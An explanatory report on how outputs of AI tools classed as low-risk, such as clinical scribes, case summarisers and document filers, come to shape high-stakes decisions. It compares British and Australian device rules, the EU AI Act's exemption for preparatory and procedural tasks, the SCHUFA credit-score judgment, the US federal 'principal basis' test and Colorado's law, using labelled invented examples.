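# How low-risk uses of AI come to shape high-stakes decisions

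## Risk tiers and the reuse of AI outputs

Regulators and many organisations that use AI sort AI systems into risk tiers by purpose. A program that suggests diagnoses is in a high tier, which carries duties such as outside certification and monitoring after sale, while one that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients is in a low tier, with few duties or none. Similar lines separate clerical work from judgment in courts, police forces and benefit offices.

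But the judgment relies on the clerical work. An upstream output is a note, summary, code, draft or score that AI produces in a supporting task, and a downstream decision is a later decision about a person that relies on that output. An error in an upstream output may matter little to the person who asked for it but a great deal to the person it describes. The risk tier usually reflects only the supporting task.

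### Why the use decides the tier

Sorting AI systems by use makes sense because software alone determines neither how likely harm is nor how severe it would be. *Article 3*, where the European Commission sets out the EU AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the two. The same language model can draft a party invitation, which needs no safety file, or a hospital discharge letter. The Act therefore looks to a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider is the body that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the body that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a transcription tool.

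A tool's risk tier therefore depends largely on how its provider describes it. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on AI scribes, which record a conversation and draft a note from it. Under this guidance, a scribe that only summarises a consultation for the doctor to review is not a medical device, but the same software becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A scribe that suggests diagnoses is still a device even if its maker warns that it is not for diagnosis.

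Whether a product counts as a medical device, and in which class, affects what its maker must do. A device in class IIa or above needs certification from an outside body. The maker of a product that is not a device has no duty under device law to monitor it for problems after sale, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, an account of a February 2026 meeting of manufacturers, clinicians, regulators and others.

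These risk tiers rest on the assumption that a task's output is used only for that task. The MHRA comes close to stating this assumption. Software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts may produce text of real value to clinical decisions, but in the agency's view documenting the meeting has no inherent medical purpose, "regardless of the documentation's clinical utility". This is a coherent way to decide what counts as a medical device, but it doesn't show how much harm a bad summary can do, because it leaves out how people go on to use the summary.

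### An invented clinic note

Suppose a man of 61 visits a private clinic in Britain about a painful knee. He tells the doctor that he has finished eight weeks of physiotherapy without relief, and mentions on his way out that stairs now leave him breathless. The clinic's AI scribe transcribes all of this correctly, but its draft note records only "physiotherapy discussed" and omits his breathlessness. The draft also names the wrong knee. The doctor corrects the knee, misses the other two errors and signs the note.

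Software then turns the signed note into entries for the patient's problem list, suggests a billing code for knee pain and drafts a referral letter to a surgeon. The surgeon reads the letter, sees no reason to ask about breathing, and requests a scan. At the insurer, another program summarizes the letter and the claim in half a page. A claims handler reads the summary and refuses to pay because the policy requires a course of physiotherapy first.

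The MHRA guidance covers nearly all of the clinic's software when each function is considered separately. The transcript, the summary, the structured entries for the problem list, the codes and the draft letter each match one of its worked examples, and in each example the product is not a medical device. The examples generally require that a clinician review the output and that the tool add no clinical suggestions of its own. For codes, the tool must match terms that someone spoke and not deduce a diagnosis. The insurer's program is not a scribe. It has a different provider and purpose, and this guidance does not cover it.

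The tiers in this example are all correct, but nobody has had to ask what happens when an incomplete summary passes through a coder, a letter-writer and a claims office. The MHRA tells makers to consider a product's functions within the wider clinical workflow and to design against foreseeable misuse. But that advice concerns what the product does, and the problem here is where its text goes.

The line between scribes that are medical devices and those that aren't is also less settled than the worked examples make it look. TORTUS, a company whose scribe turns consultations into notes and letters, had declared its product a class I medical device by the time of the MHRA workshop, whereas the very similar scribe in the later guidance is not classed as a device. A product in a low tier can also still carry duties. If the clinic belonged to the National Health Service, the supplier would have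 to meet a clinical safety standard whether or not the scribe was a device, and the clinic would need its own safety case and hazard log, as NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains. NHS England also suggests asking suppliers whether the user controls what the product writes into downstream systems. This comes closest to assessing the whole path, but it covers only one organisation's use of one product and so would leave out the insurer.

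*AI Scribe Safety*, a commentary by the radiology researchers Sorin and Klang (2026), describes the same path in general terms. A signed note may reach another clinician, a later note that copies it forward, a referral, an order, a billing code, a quality measure, a disease registry or another AI tool. Sorin and Klang argue that a doctor's review cannot catch everything, and that omissions are especially hard to spot because the note doesn't show what is missing. The commentary reports no data of its own on how often this happens. Most evaluations of scribes stop at the quality of the first draft, and Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors after the note is signed.

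### Four routes from a low tier to a high-stakes decision

There are at least four ways an output can reach a decision that nobody assessed it for. The route matters because many legal controls apply only when somebody changes a use, and some of these routes involve no such change.

One way a low-risk output can come to shape a high-stakes decision is through reuse by somebody else. The surgeon uses the referral letter as intended, but the insurer uses a text written for care to decide a payment. The text's purpose can change in this way even though the tool's purpose stays the same. The clinic still used the scribe as its instructions describe, and its maker made no new claims. The insurer never received those instructions and may not know that AI wrote the sentence on which it based its refusal.

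A low-risk tool can also become a higher-risk one when somebody changes its use by adding functions. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes a July 2025 report by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator of medicines and devices. According to the report, developers held that AI scribes only summarise, but users said that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond what the clinician had identified. Most scribes did not yet have such features, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*, so "frequently" probably describes only some products. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reported that, after twelve months of talks with suppliers, the TGA moved to enforcement against those whose scribes worked as medical devices without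 approval.

Users can also give a system new functions. NHS England warns that a user can unintentionally push a scribe beyond its intended purpose by typing an instruction, such as asking what the consultation missed. The EU AI Act addresses deliberate repurposing by placing the provider's duties on whoever changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who screens CVs with Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, after Microsoft has forbidden that use. The employer might become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. The EU has postponed these duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Still, existing law handles this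 route best of the four, because a regulator can point to a change in how the system is used.

Reliance on software can also grow when neither the software nor its instructions change. The MHRA treats some decision-support software as mere reference material because professionals "ultimately rely on their own knowledge", but how much they do so can change over time. In the first week, the doctor with the knee patient might check every line of a draft against memory. After a few hundred good drafts, a glance may feel like enough, even though the doctor still reviews and signs each one as the instructions require. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and NHS England lists it among the risks of scribes.

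Under British device law, a device allows "direct diagnosis", and so belongs in a higher class, if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis. But this test applies only to products that already qualify as devices, and they qualify by their purpose. A summary could therefore be decisive in practice for years without ever being tested. Participants at the MHRA workshop raised this gap, saying that current rules do not specifically consider how software may influence clinical workflows indirectly, for example by leading to additional diagnoses, accurate or not. The participants work with the rules, but their view is not MHRA policy. The EU AI Act addresses influence more directly, by exempting some supporting tasks in high-risk areas on the ground that they do not materially influence the decision.

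The last route is a chain of low-risk tools, each of which uses the previous one's output. Testing the tools one at a time can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that four programs in a row each carry a given fact forward correctly 97 times in 100, and that their errors are independent. The whole chain then gets the fact right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89 times in 100, so it fails a 95% accuracy test that each tool passes. Human review along the way would improve the figure, but only where the reviewer has another source for the fact, and the claims handler has none. The workshop participants pointed out that even a low error rate affects many patients at scale, and that a mistake about an allergy is worse than most other mistakes in a summary, so the danger depends on content that can't be known in advance from a description of the task.

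The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes use that results from interaction with other AI systems, but only when that use departs from the system's intended purpose. In the clinic's chain, the scribe, the coder and the insurer's summarizing program are all used as intended, so the definition doesn't apply.

### The older idea of function creep

Scholars called part of this "function creep" long before AI scribes existed. An early definition, in the Encyclopedia of Biometrics entry *Function Creep* (2009), is the use of data beyond the purposes intended at collection, such as using a face image to determine gender or ethnicity rather than identity. Campaigners applied the term to Eurodac, the EU's database of biometric and personal information about asylum seekers. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* objects that authorities used the information for new purposes,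 breaking promises they had made when they collected it. The public administration scholar de Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep* ("How likely is function creep"), argued that such drift is structural, because policymakers tend to use existing instruments for purposes nobody originally had in mind.

The term "function creep" is popular, but it had no careful analysis until the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops supplied one in *The concept of function creep* (2021). Koops defines it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning what the system is supposed to do, that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system does, imperceptible because each step looks like slightly more of the same, and contestable because people should have argued about it and did not. The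 paper's longer abstract on The Living Library distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation by this missing argument, and says the change causes concern partly because nobody has properly acknowledged it as a change in kind. Koops recommends that those responsible regularly assess how a system functions and, where it has crept, either argue openly that the new activity fits what the system is supposed to do or take measures to make it more acceptable.

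In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, the researcher Arif Kornweitz argues that this concedes too much to the idea of a fixed purpose, because people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed and so creep is how such systems normally operate. A company can easily turn the access system at its gate into an attendance tracker, for example. Kornweitz also describes a case in which the mere possibility of a new use put people at risk, though no software had changed. When the World Food Programme announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, a data-analytics firm with ties to American intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of passing data to the Americans. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

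That case is relevant to the clinic note, which fits Koops's definition poorly because the scribe only drafts notes, which is its proper activity. The "system" could be defined to include the clinic, the surgeon and the insurer, but it would then have no single owner who could hold the discussion Koops asks for. The broader term "scope creep" means the gradual use of a tool or its outputs for purposes beyond those anyone assessed it for. It fits the note better, but it also covers things that need different controls.

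European data protection law has an established rule for the reuse of personal data, called purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that whoever collects personal data must specify the purpose and must not process the data further in a way incompatible with it, unless there is a separate legal basis such as consent. A rule for the reuse of AI tools is so far mainly a proposal. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine a hospital research group that trains a model to detect psychiatric conditions from patients' voices, and an insurer that obtains the model and runs it on applicants who phone in. Data protection law may not restrict the transfer, since the trained model can count as anonymous data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose restricting the model's use to the purpose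 for which researchers collected its training data.

Neither control is enough in the knee patient's case. A rule that ties a model to its purpose would not apply, because the insurer never acquired the scribe or ran it on anybody. Purpose limitation does apply, because the letter contains personal data, but the patient can consent to the insurer reading it, which makes the reuse lawful. Consent does not make the letter accurate enough for its new reader. Errors in a draft note may be tolerable for a doctor who was in the room and can correct "physiotherapy discussed" from memory, but the claims handler has only the written words to rely on.

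## How the EU AI Act exempts preparatory and procedural tasks

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are built for the uses listed in Annex III, such as helping to decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a job. Article 6(3) exempts systems that only do supporting work and don't materially influence the decision. Lawyers call this exemption the filter. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, gives the fullest official account of how the filter should work, but it is not binding.

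If the knee patient's clinic and insurer had been in an EU country, the filter would probably have been irrelevant. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in private health insurance, but not claims decisions. The program that summarized the referral letter would therefore not be classed as high-risk, however much it influenced the claims handler. Most high-risk medical AI is classed that way because device law requires outside certification, and the filter doesn't apply to those systems. A benefits office is a better test of the filter because Annex III does cover it.

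### From a listed use to an exemption

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses. For public benefits, for example, the listed use is evaluating whether a person is eligible and granting or refusing the benefit.

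A provider first checks whether its system's intended purpose is on this list. The European Commission disregards human involvement at this step, because an official who checks the output doesn't change what the system is for. A system with a listed purpose is high-risk unless it meets one of the filter's four conditions. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that the draft therefore has three kinds of examples: systems that are high-risk, systems that are not, and systems that would be high-risk without Article 6(3).

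A high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight, among other things. If the filter exempts a system, the provider's and deployer's duties under the Act's chapter on high-risk systems do not apply. People also lose the right under Article 86 to an explanation of certain decisions based on the system's output.

An AI system can qualify for the exemption by performing a narrow procedural task, which changes the form or arrangement of information. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates as examples. The European Commission adds the example of visa office software that scans each file, converts it to text, puts items into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The software loses the exemption if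 it ranks or hides documents, labels them as more or less useful, suggests next steps or indicates whom to believe.

A system can also qualify by improving work that a person has already completed, such as by polishing the language of a finished report. The human work must come first. A tool that writes a draft for a person to edit, as AI scribes do, cannot meet this condition, even if the final text is identical to one that a person drafted and the tool polished.

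The European Commission also accepts tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, but an improvement must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. A good contradiction-finder probably can't guarantee this, since an official who learns of a real contradiction may well change the decision. The Commission would presumably attribute that change to the official.

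The condition on decision patterns allows AI a more substantive role. A school might run software over a teacher's past grades to look for anomalies, or a benefits agency might check completed eligibility decisions against earlier ones. The software may prompt somebody to revise a decision, but only after a person has finished the original assessment and only through "proper" human review. The European Commission interprets "proper" review as a comprehensive one that looks again at what went into the original assessment. The software must flag a discrepancy and give information about it, but it can't work out criteria from old decisions and propose a new result.

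The remaining condition covers preparatory tasks, which take place before the assessment begins. Recital 53 mentions indexing, searching, linking data and translating initial documents, and requires the possible impact on the later assessment to be "very low". The European Commission distinguishes general information from output about the case. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could qualify because it doesn't analyze the applicant's situation, but it couldn't qualify if it recommended a result or evaluated the case.

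A summary of the applicant's own file falls between these two examples. It needn't recommend anything, but it isn't general information either, and writing it requires choosing which facts the officer will read. Under the draft, output that informs an official's assessment counts as preparatory "only if" it is a general input or factor, which, read strictly, excludes most case summaries.

A system that meets a condition for exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In the European Commission's view, merely sorting people by age or sex doesn't necessarily count, because profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgment. The person profiled doesn't have to be the applicant. For example, software that looks for deviations from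 a company's usual recruitment decisions loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' characteristics in the process.

This bar could also apply to some summaries. A program that lists an applicant's three previous addresses is probably not profiling, but the same program might at another time describe the applicant's housing history as unstable, which is arguably a judgment about the person.

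### How the filter was made

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no general exemption for preparatory or procedural tasks. It classified any system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk, although the preamble exempted ancillary administrative work in courts, such as anonymizing judgments.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, wanted a narrower rule. Their position of December 2022 exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 instead classified a system with a listed use as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers that thought their systems fell below that threshold would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object.

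The tests of influence on the outcome and potential for harm can conflict. Software that assigns jobseekers to one of two nearly identical courses fully determines the outcome but can do little harm. Translating an asylum seeker's statement seems only to support the decision, yet if the software gets one word wrong, the result could be disastrous.

The final text, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, takes elements from each earlier version. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and sets out four conditions under which the exemption applies. Negotiators dropped Parliament's requirement that providers notify authorities in advance. Providers instead document and register their own conclusion that a system is exempt, and no authority has to review it before the product goes on sale.

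Both the idea and its wording drew heavy criticism during the negotiations. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil-society organizations asked for a return to the Commission's version, arguing that companies would have the power and motive to classify their own systems as exempt. The following month, Parliament's legal service objected in an opinion that the proposed conditions gave developers a lot of discretion in judging their own systems and would create legal uncertainty.

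Still, the case for having some filter is strong. Without one, a duplicate detector built for visa offices would need the same kinds of documentation, testing and oversight as software that assesses whether applicants are telling the truth. Much of the cost of compliance would come from tools that rarely hurt anyone, and supervisors would have to divide their attention among all of them. Agencies might even avoid products designed for their work and use generic office software instead.

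The objection to self-classification needs some qualification, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance anyway. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that the certification codes for outside bodies currently cover only the biometric systems in Annex III. But a provider that exempts itself has to keep little more than a record of its reasons, while one that accepts the high-risk tier must keep technical documentation and monitor its system after sale, which could reveal a mistake in its assessment.

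### Whether the four conditions are the whole test

Under recital 53, a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of decision-making. It is unclear how this definition relates to the four conditions, and paragraph 88 of the draft guidelines supports two readings. The European Commission writes there that a system meeting one condition may qualify "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and that no separate assessment of risk takes place. But it also writes that the conditions should be interpreted narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome.

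Suppose a benefits office refuses anyone who earns more than €1,400 a month, and uses software to read applicants' payslips and enter their monthly income in a form. The software turns unstructured data into structured data, which recital 53 gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the figure it enters can decide whether an applicant is refused. The software is exempt if meeting one of the exemption's conditions is enough, but high-risk if it must also have no material influence on the decision.

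The Commission could reply that extracting a decisive fact isn't "narrow" or "procedural" if those words are read in light of material influence. That result is sensible, but the interpretation reintroduces a separate test, so a provider can no longer tell from the type of task alone whether its product qualifies. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

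In paragraph 76, the European Commission exempts procedural or preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system only if they are genuinely separable from it and don't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case. In paragraph 106, however, it treats indexing and searching as preparatory because they add structure to the inputs of a later assessment. An index of a claimant's file seems to fit both descriptions, so these paragraphs don't settle the matter.

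Material influence is hard to judge partly because its definition doesn't distinguish between a tool's correct outputs and its errors. An accurate translation of a letter seems to have no influence of its own because it adds nothing to the letter, but a translation that drops the word "not" can reverse the decision. Most clerical tools will pass the test if it concerns correct outputs, but far fewer will if it concerns errors. Recital 53 refers to the "possible impact" of a preparatory output, which suggests that errors count, but it also lists translation among its examples, which suggests that they mostly don't.

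Paragraph 88 can also work against providers, because the four conditions are exhaustive. A system that meets none of them stays in the high-risk tier even if its provider can show that it is harmless. Parliament's "significant risk" test remains mainly as the rationale for the conditions.

### Human review, joined systems and general-purpose tools

The draft is much clearer on human review. A provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to check its output. The degree of human involvement can serve only as evidence that the task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves something a person has already done. This is stricter than the British approach to AI scribes, where a clinician's review generally helps keep a summarizing tool outside medical device law.

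The European Commission also tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting a product into smaller parts. AI systems that form part of a larger one count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so a module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate a series of linked actions. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) reads the draft as treating the analysis and filtering of job applications as one continuous high-risk process when the analysis may restrict access to jobs.

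This rule partly addresses the problem of chained low-risk tools. A company couldn't sell a benefits office an extractor, a summarizer and a scoring program as one package and then exempt the first two by describing them separately. The rule works because someone has configured the parts for a common purpose, and an authority can ask them to explain the whole system.

Chains that nobody designed are harder to classify. Suppose a private charity uses AI to write up its interviews with homeless people, and a benefits office later receives the notes and summarizes them with its own software. The two organizations bought their tools independently and for different reasons. The European Commission's draft excludes from the high-risk tier functions that are separable, are put into service independently and "do not contribute to a high-risk purpose". The charity's tool is separable and independent,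 but its notes do contribute to a decision on benefits. The draft leaves open whether the tool itself contributes to that purpose when its provider never intended it. The emphasis elsewhere on intended purpose suggests that the tool does not.

Providers often advertise general-purpose assistants for almost any kind of work. If the advertising, instructions and terms of service present a tool as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

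Such an assistant would probably not qualify for the exemption, because drafting, recommending and evaluating on request goes beyond a narrow or preparatory task. The obvious response for a provider is to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently. An employer or agency that goes ahead with an excluded use may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. These exclusions should make it clearer who is responsible, but they won't stop an official from pasting a case file into a chat window.

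### What a test before marketing cannot detect

A provider must classify its system before selling it or putting it into service. This timing makes sense because a high-risk system has to comply with the requirements from that moment, and a company can't prepare for duties that depend on habits its customers haven't formed. But whether a system materially influences decisions depends partly on how people make them, and at that point nobody has yet used the system to make one.

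Suppose an agency buys document-filing software that is properly exempt and uses it for 20,000 applications a year, each with 12 documents. The software puts one document in 200 into the wrong folder, or 1,200 a year. At first, caseworkers look through every folder and find nine in ten of the misplaced documents, leaving 120 a year unread. Later they come to trust the folders and find only half, leaving 600 unread. In this invented example, the number of affected people can rise fivefold while the software, its instructions and its error rate stay the same. None of this would oblige the provider to classify the product again.

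An authority can review the classification later, but it would be reviewing a conclusion about the system's intended purpose. It has some room to argue, because the legal definition of "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use. If a provider's sales material promises that caseworkers will no longer have to open the file, the provider has described a more influential product than a filing system. If the provider has made no such promise, the authority would have to argue that caseworkers' habits show what the provider intended, which seems hard to defend.

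The Commission can also change the four conditions by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation made under powers in the Act. To do that well, it would need evidence of how exempted tools affect decisions in practice. Logging and monitoring after sale would supply some of that evidence, but they are among the duties that the exemption removes.

### Registration, penalties and start dates

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, state which condition for exemption it meets and why, and explain why it does no profiling. This list does not include error rates or evidence of how users treat the output. Market surveillance authorities, the national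 bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the document at any time.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council kept the duty. In the preamble to the final regulation of July 2026, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the same regulation reduces the information that providers must enter. They no longer have to give a short summary of the grounds for the exemption (point 7) or list the member states where the system is available (point 9).

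A claimant's lawyer who looks up an exempted system will therefore find its provider, its intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies, which is the part most open to dispute. An agency considering buying the system won't find out either, unless the provider shares its assessment. The public will see even less about tools for policing, migration, asylum and border control, because Article 49 puts their entries in a closed section of the database and leaves out even the condition claimed.

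If an authority doubts an exemption, Article 80 allows it to evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The provider faces a fine if it fails to comply, or if the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules. A company that made an honest mistake gets a chance to correct it. That seems fair while the conditions are so uncertain, but a provider that claims a doubtful exemption also faces few consequences until an authority investigates.

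The European Union postponed the filter, along with the other high-risk rules for Annex III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. Only one of those standards had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for the guidelines before it published the draft, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). It then extended the public consultation by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted it by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court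 of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret "material influence".

Many tools will be in use before the high-risk duties apply. Under the European Union's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date has to meet those duties only if its design later changes significantly. This also applies to new copies of an unchanged model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers, schools and lenders have no deadline. In 2027, a private employer could buy a program that summarizes job applications, and in 2029 its recruiters could stop reading the applications themselves. If the program's design hadn't changed significantly, the high-risk duties would still not apply, even if the program could never have qualified for the exemption for preparatory and procedural tasks.

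## How other laws decide when supporting AI counts

The EU AI Act's filter depends mostly on what a provider says its tool is for. Several other laws use different tests to separate tools that only inform a person from tools that help to decide. Some tests depend on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the output, and others on the output's form, such as whether it is a score or a summary. As a result, one law can cover a tool that another does not.

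### A credit score that counted as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for how likely OQ was to repay. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline, arguing that it supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Under SCHUFA's argument, Article 22 would not have covered a final decision made by the lender's staff, because it wasn't solely automated, or the score, because SCHUFA made no decision. The EU's Court of Justice saw a "lacuna in legal protection" if the score counted only as a "preparatory act", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate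 Across Sectors*. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court relied on the referring German court's statement that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The Court did not examine lending files itself, and its judgment sets no threshold for "strongly".

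Under the AI Act, a provider classifies its system before selling it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the customer uses it, so the same score can count as a decision at one lender but not at another. If loan officers gradually stop looking at anything else, the score becomes a decision even though SCHUFA has changed nothing. The drawback is that SCHUFA's duties then depend on lenders' habits, which it can only partly observe.

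The judgment already applies throughout the EU, but it is unclear how far it extends beyond scores. A summary doesn't make a prediction or have an "insufficient" value that leads to refusal, so strong reliance on it would be harder to prove. But the worry about a gap in protection applies to summaries too. In the knee patient's case, the insurer's program didn't make the decision, but the claims handler who did had read only the program's summary. A court could extend the judgment's reasoning to that program, though the judgment doesn't require it to.

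### The "principal basis" test in the US government

American federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. Under this memo, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this single category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety.

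Agencies must test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. They had a year, until April 2026, to document this, and must stop using tools that don't comply. But the memo exempts limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

A use of AI can be high-impact even with a person in the loop. According to a footnote, however, AI can be part of the process behind an important decision without being high-impact, as long as its own output is not a principal basis for the decision. A list of uses presumed to be high-impact narrows this exception. The list includes translation for an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision or action", whereas the EU AI Act's preamble gives translation as an example of preparatory work. An American agency can rebut the presumption only if an official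 does so in writing.

The government's personnel office gives the clearest account of how the test applies to summaries. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should identify what is actually used to justify a decision. Suppose software summarizes a job applicant's documents and links each statement to its source. If an official reviews the documents, judges them against the requirements and gives reasons based on them, the summary is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice approve the software's output without looking at the documents, the summary is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure.

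The memo applies the same idea to less obvious cases. Software may check a hiring file for missing documents, but an official must still certify that the file is in order, even if the software raises no warning. Draft interview questions need independent validation before use because they later affect how officials judge applicants. If an agency reuses a statistical analysis of past hiring in a decision about one person, that is a new use and needs its own assessment. These rules address the reuse of outputs, and changes in how people rely on them, more directly than the AI Act's filter does.

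They are also easy to satisfy on paper. An official can cite page 14 of an application because the summary pointed there, and the file will look as if the official reviewed the application independently. Kupor asks agencies to revisit a decision that a use is not high-impact if audits show that the review isn't working as documented. But his starting worry is that agencies use too little AI, and he regards even ranking candidates as typically not high-impact if an official can trace and certify each score. The agency judges its own tool, and the memo gives applicants no right to challenge that judgment.

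### Colorado's "material influence" and California's "human involvement"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. To qualify, an output had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing its outcome. A summary could qualify even if it had never changed a decision, though the act exempted some narrow procedural tasks.

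The 2024 act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the earlier duties to assess impacts and run a risk-management program (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). It mainly keeps requirements for notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a chance to correct factual errors, and human review where commercially reasonable.

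Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output must now "materially influence" a decision to count. It must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, constraining the options or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody decides. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal behind the law, describes material influence as a higher bar than the earlier test of "substantial factor". The main change is that an output must actually have affected the decision, whereas before it only had to be capable of doing so.

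That test doesn't apply to many clerical tools, because the definition of automated decision-making technology excludes a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A summary that omits the decisive fact can therefore change the outcome without being covered by the law. A similar exemption elsewhere in the law doesn't apply if the tool produces a score, recommendation "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. The two provisions are consistent only if a tool that draws such inferences is no longer "solely" summarizing. On that reading, listing an applicant's past addresses is exempt, but judging their housing history may not be. The AI Act draws a similar distinction for profiling.

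The law doesn't specify how to prove influence, but it allows the state's attorney general to adopt rules, including presumptions, that clarify the test. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes the October draft of these rules. The draft presumes material influence if an output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the result. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or that a consistently applied cut-off determined the result.

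Crenshaw's objection that this presumption confuses correlation with causation is logically correct. An employer that always rejects drivers without a license would have rejected an unlicensed applicant whatever the AI rating. But the employer, not the applicant, has the records that could show this, which is a good reason to make the employer explain. The presumption is less useful for summaries, because it is often hard to tell whether a neutral account of someone's file was "consistent" with a refusal.

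The draft may also bring back part of the old test. AFSA (2026), a trade association of consumer lenders, notes that the version the state later chose defines a minimal factor as one that is not a "substantial factor". An output can count as minimal if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Some influential outputs would therefore not be covered, even if the decision would have gone the other way without them. In October, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

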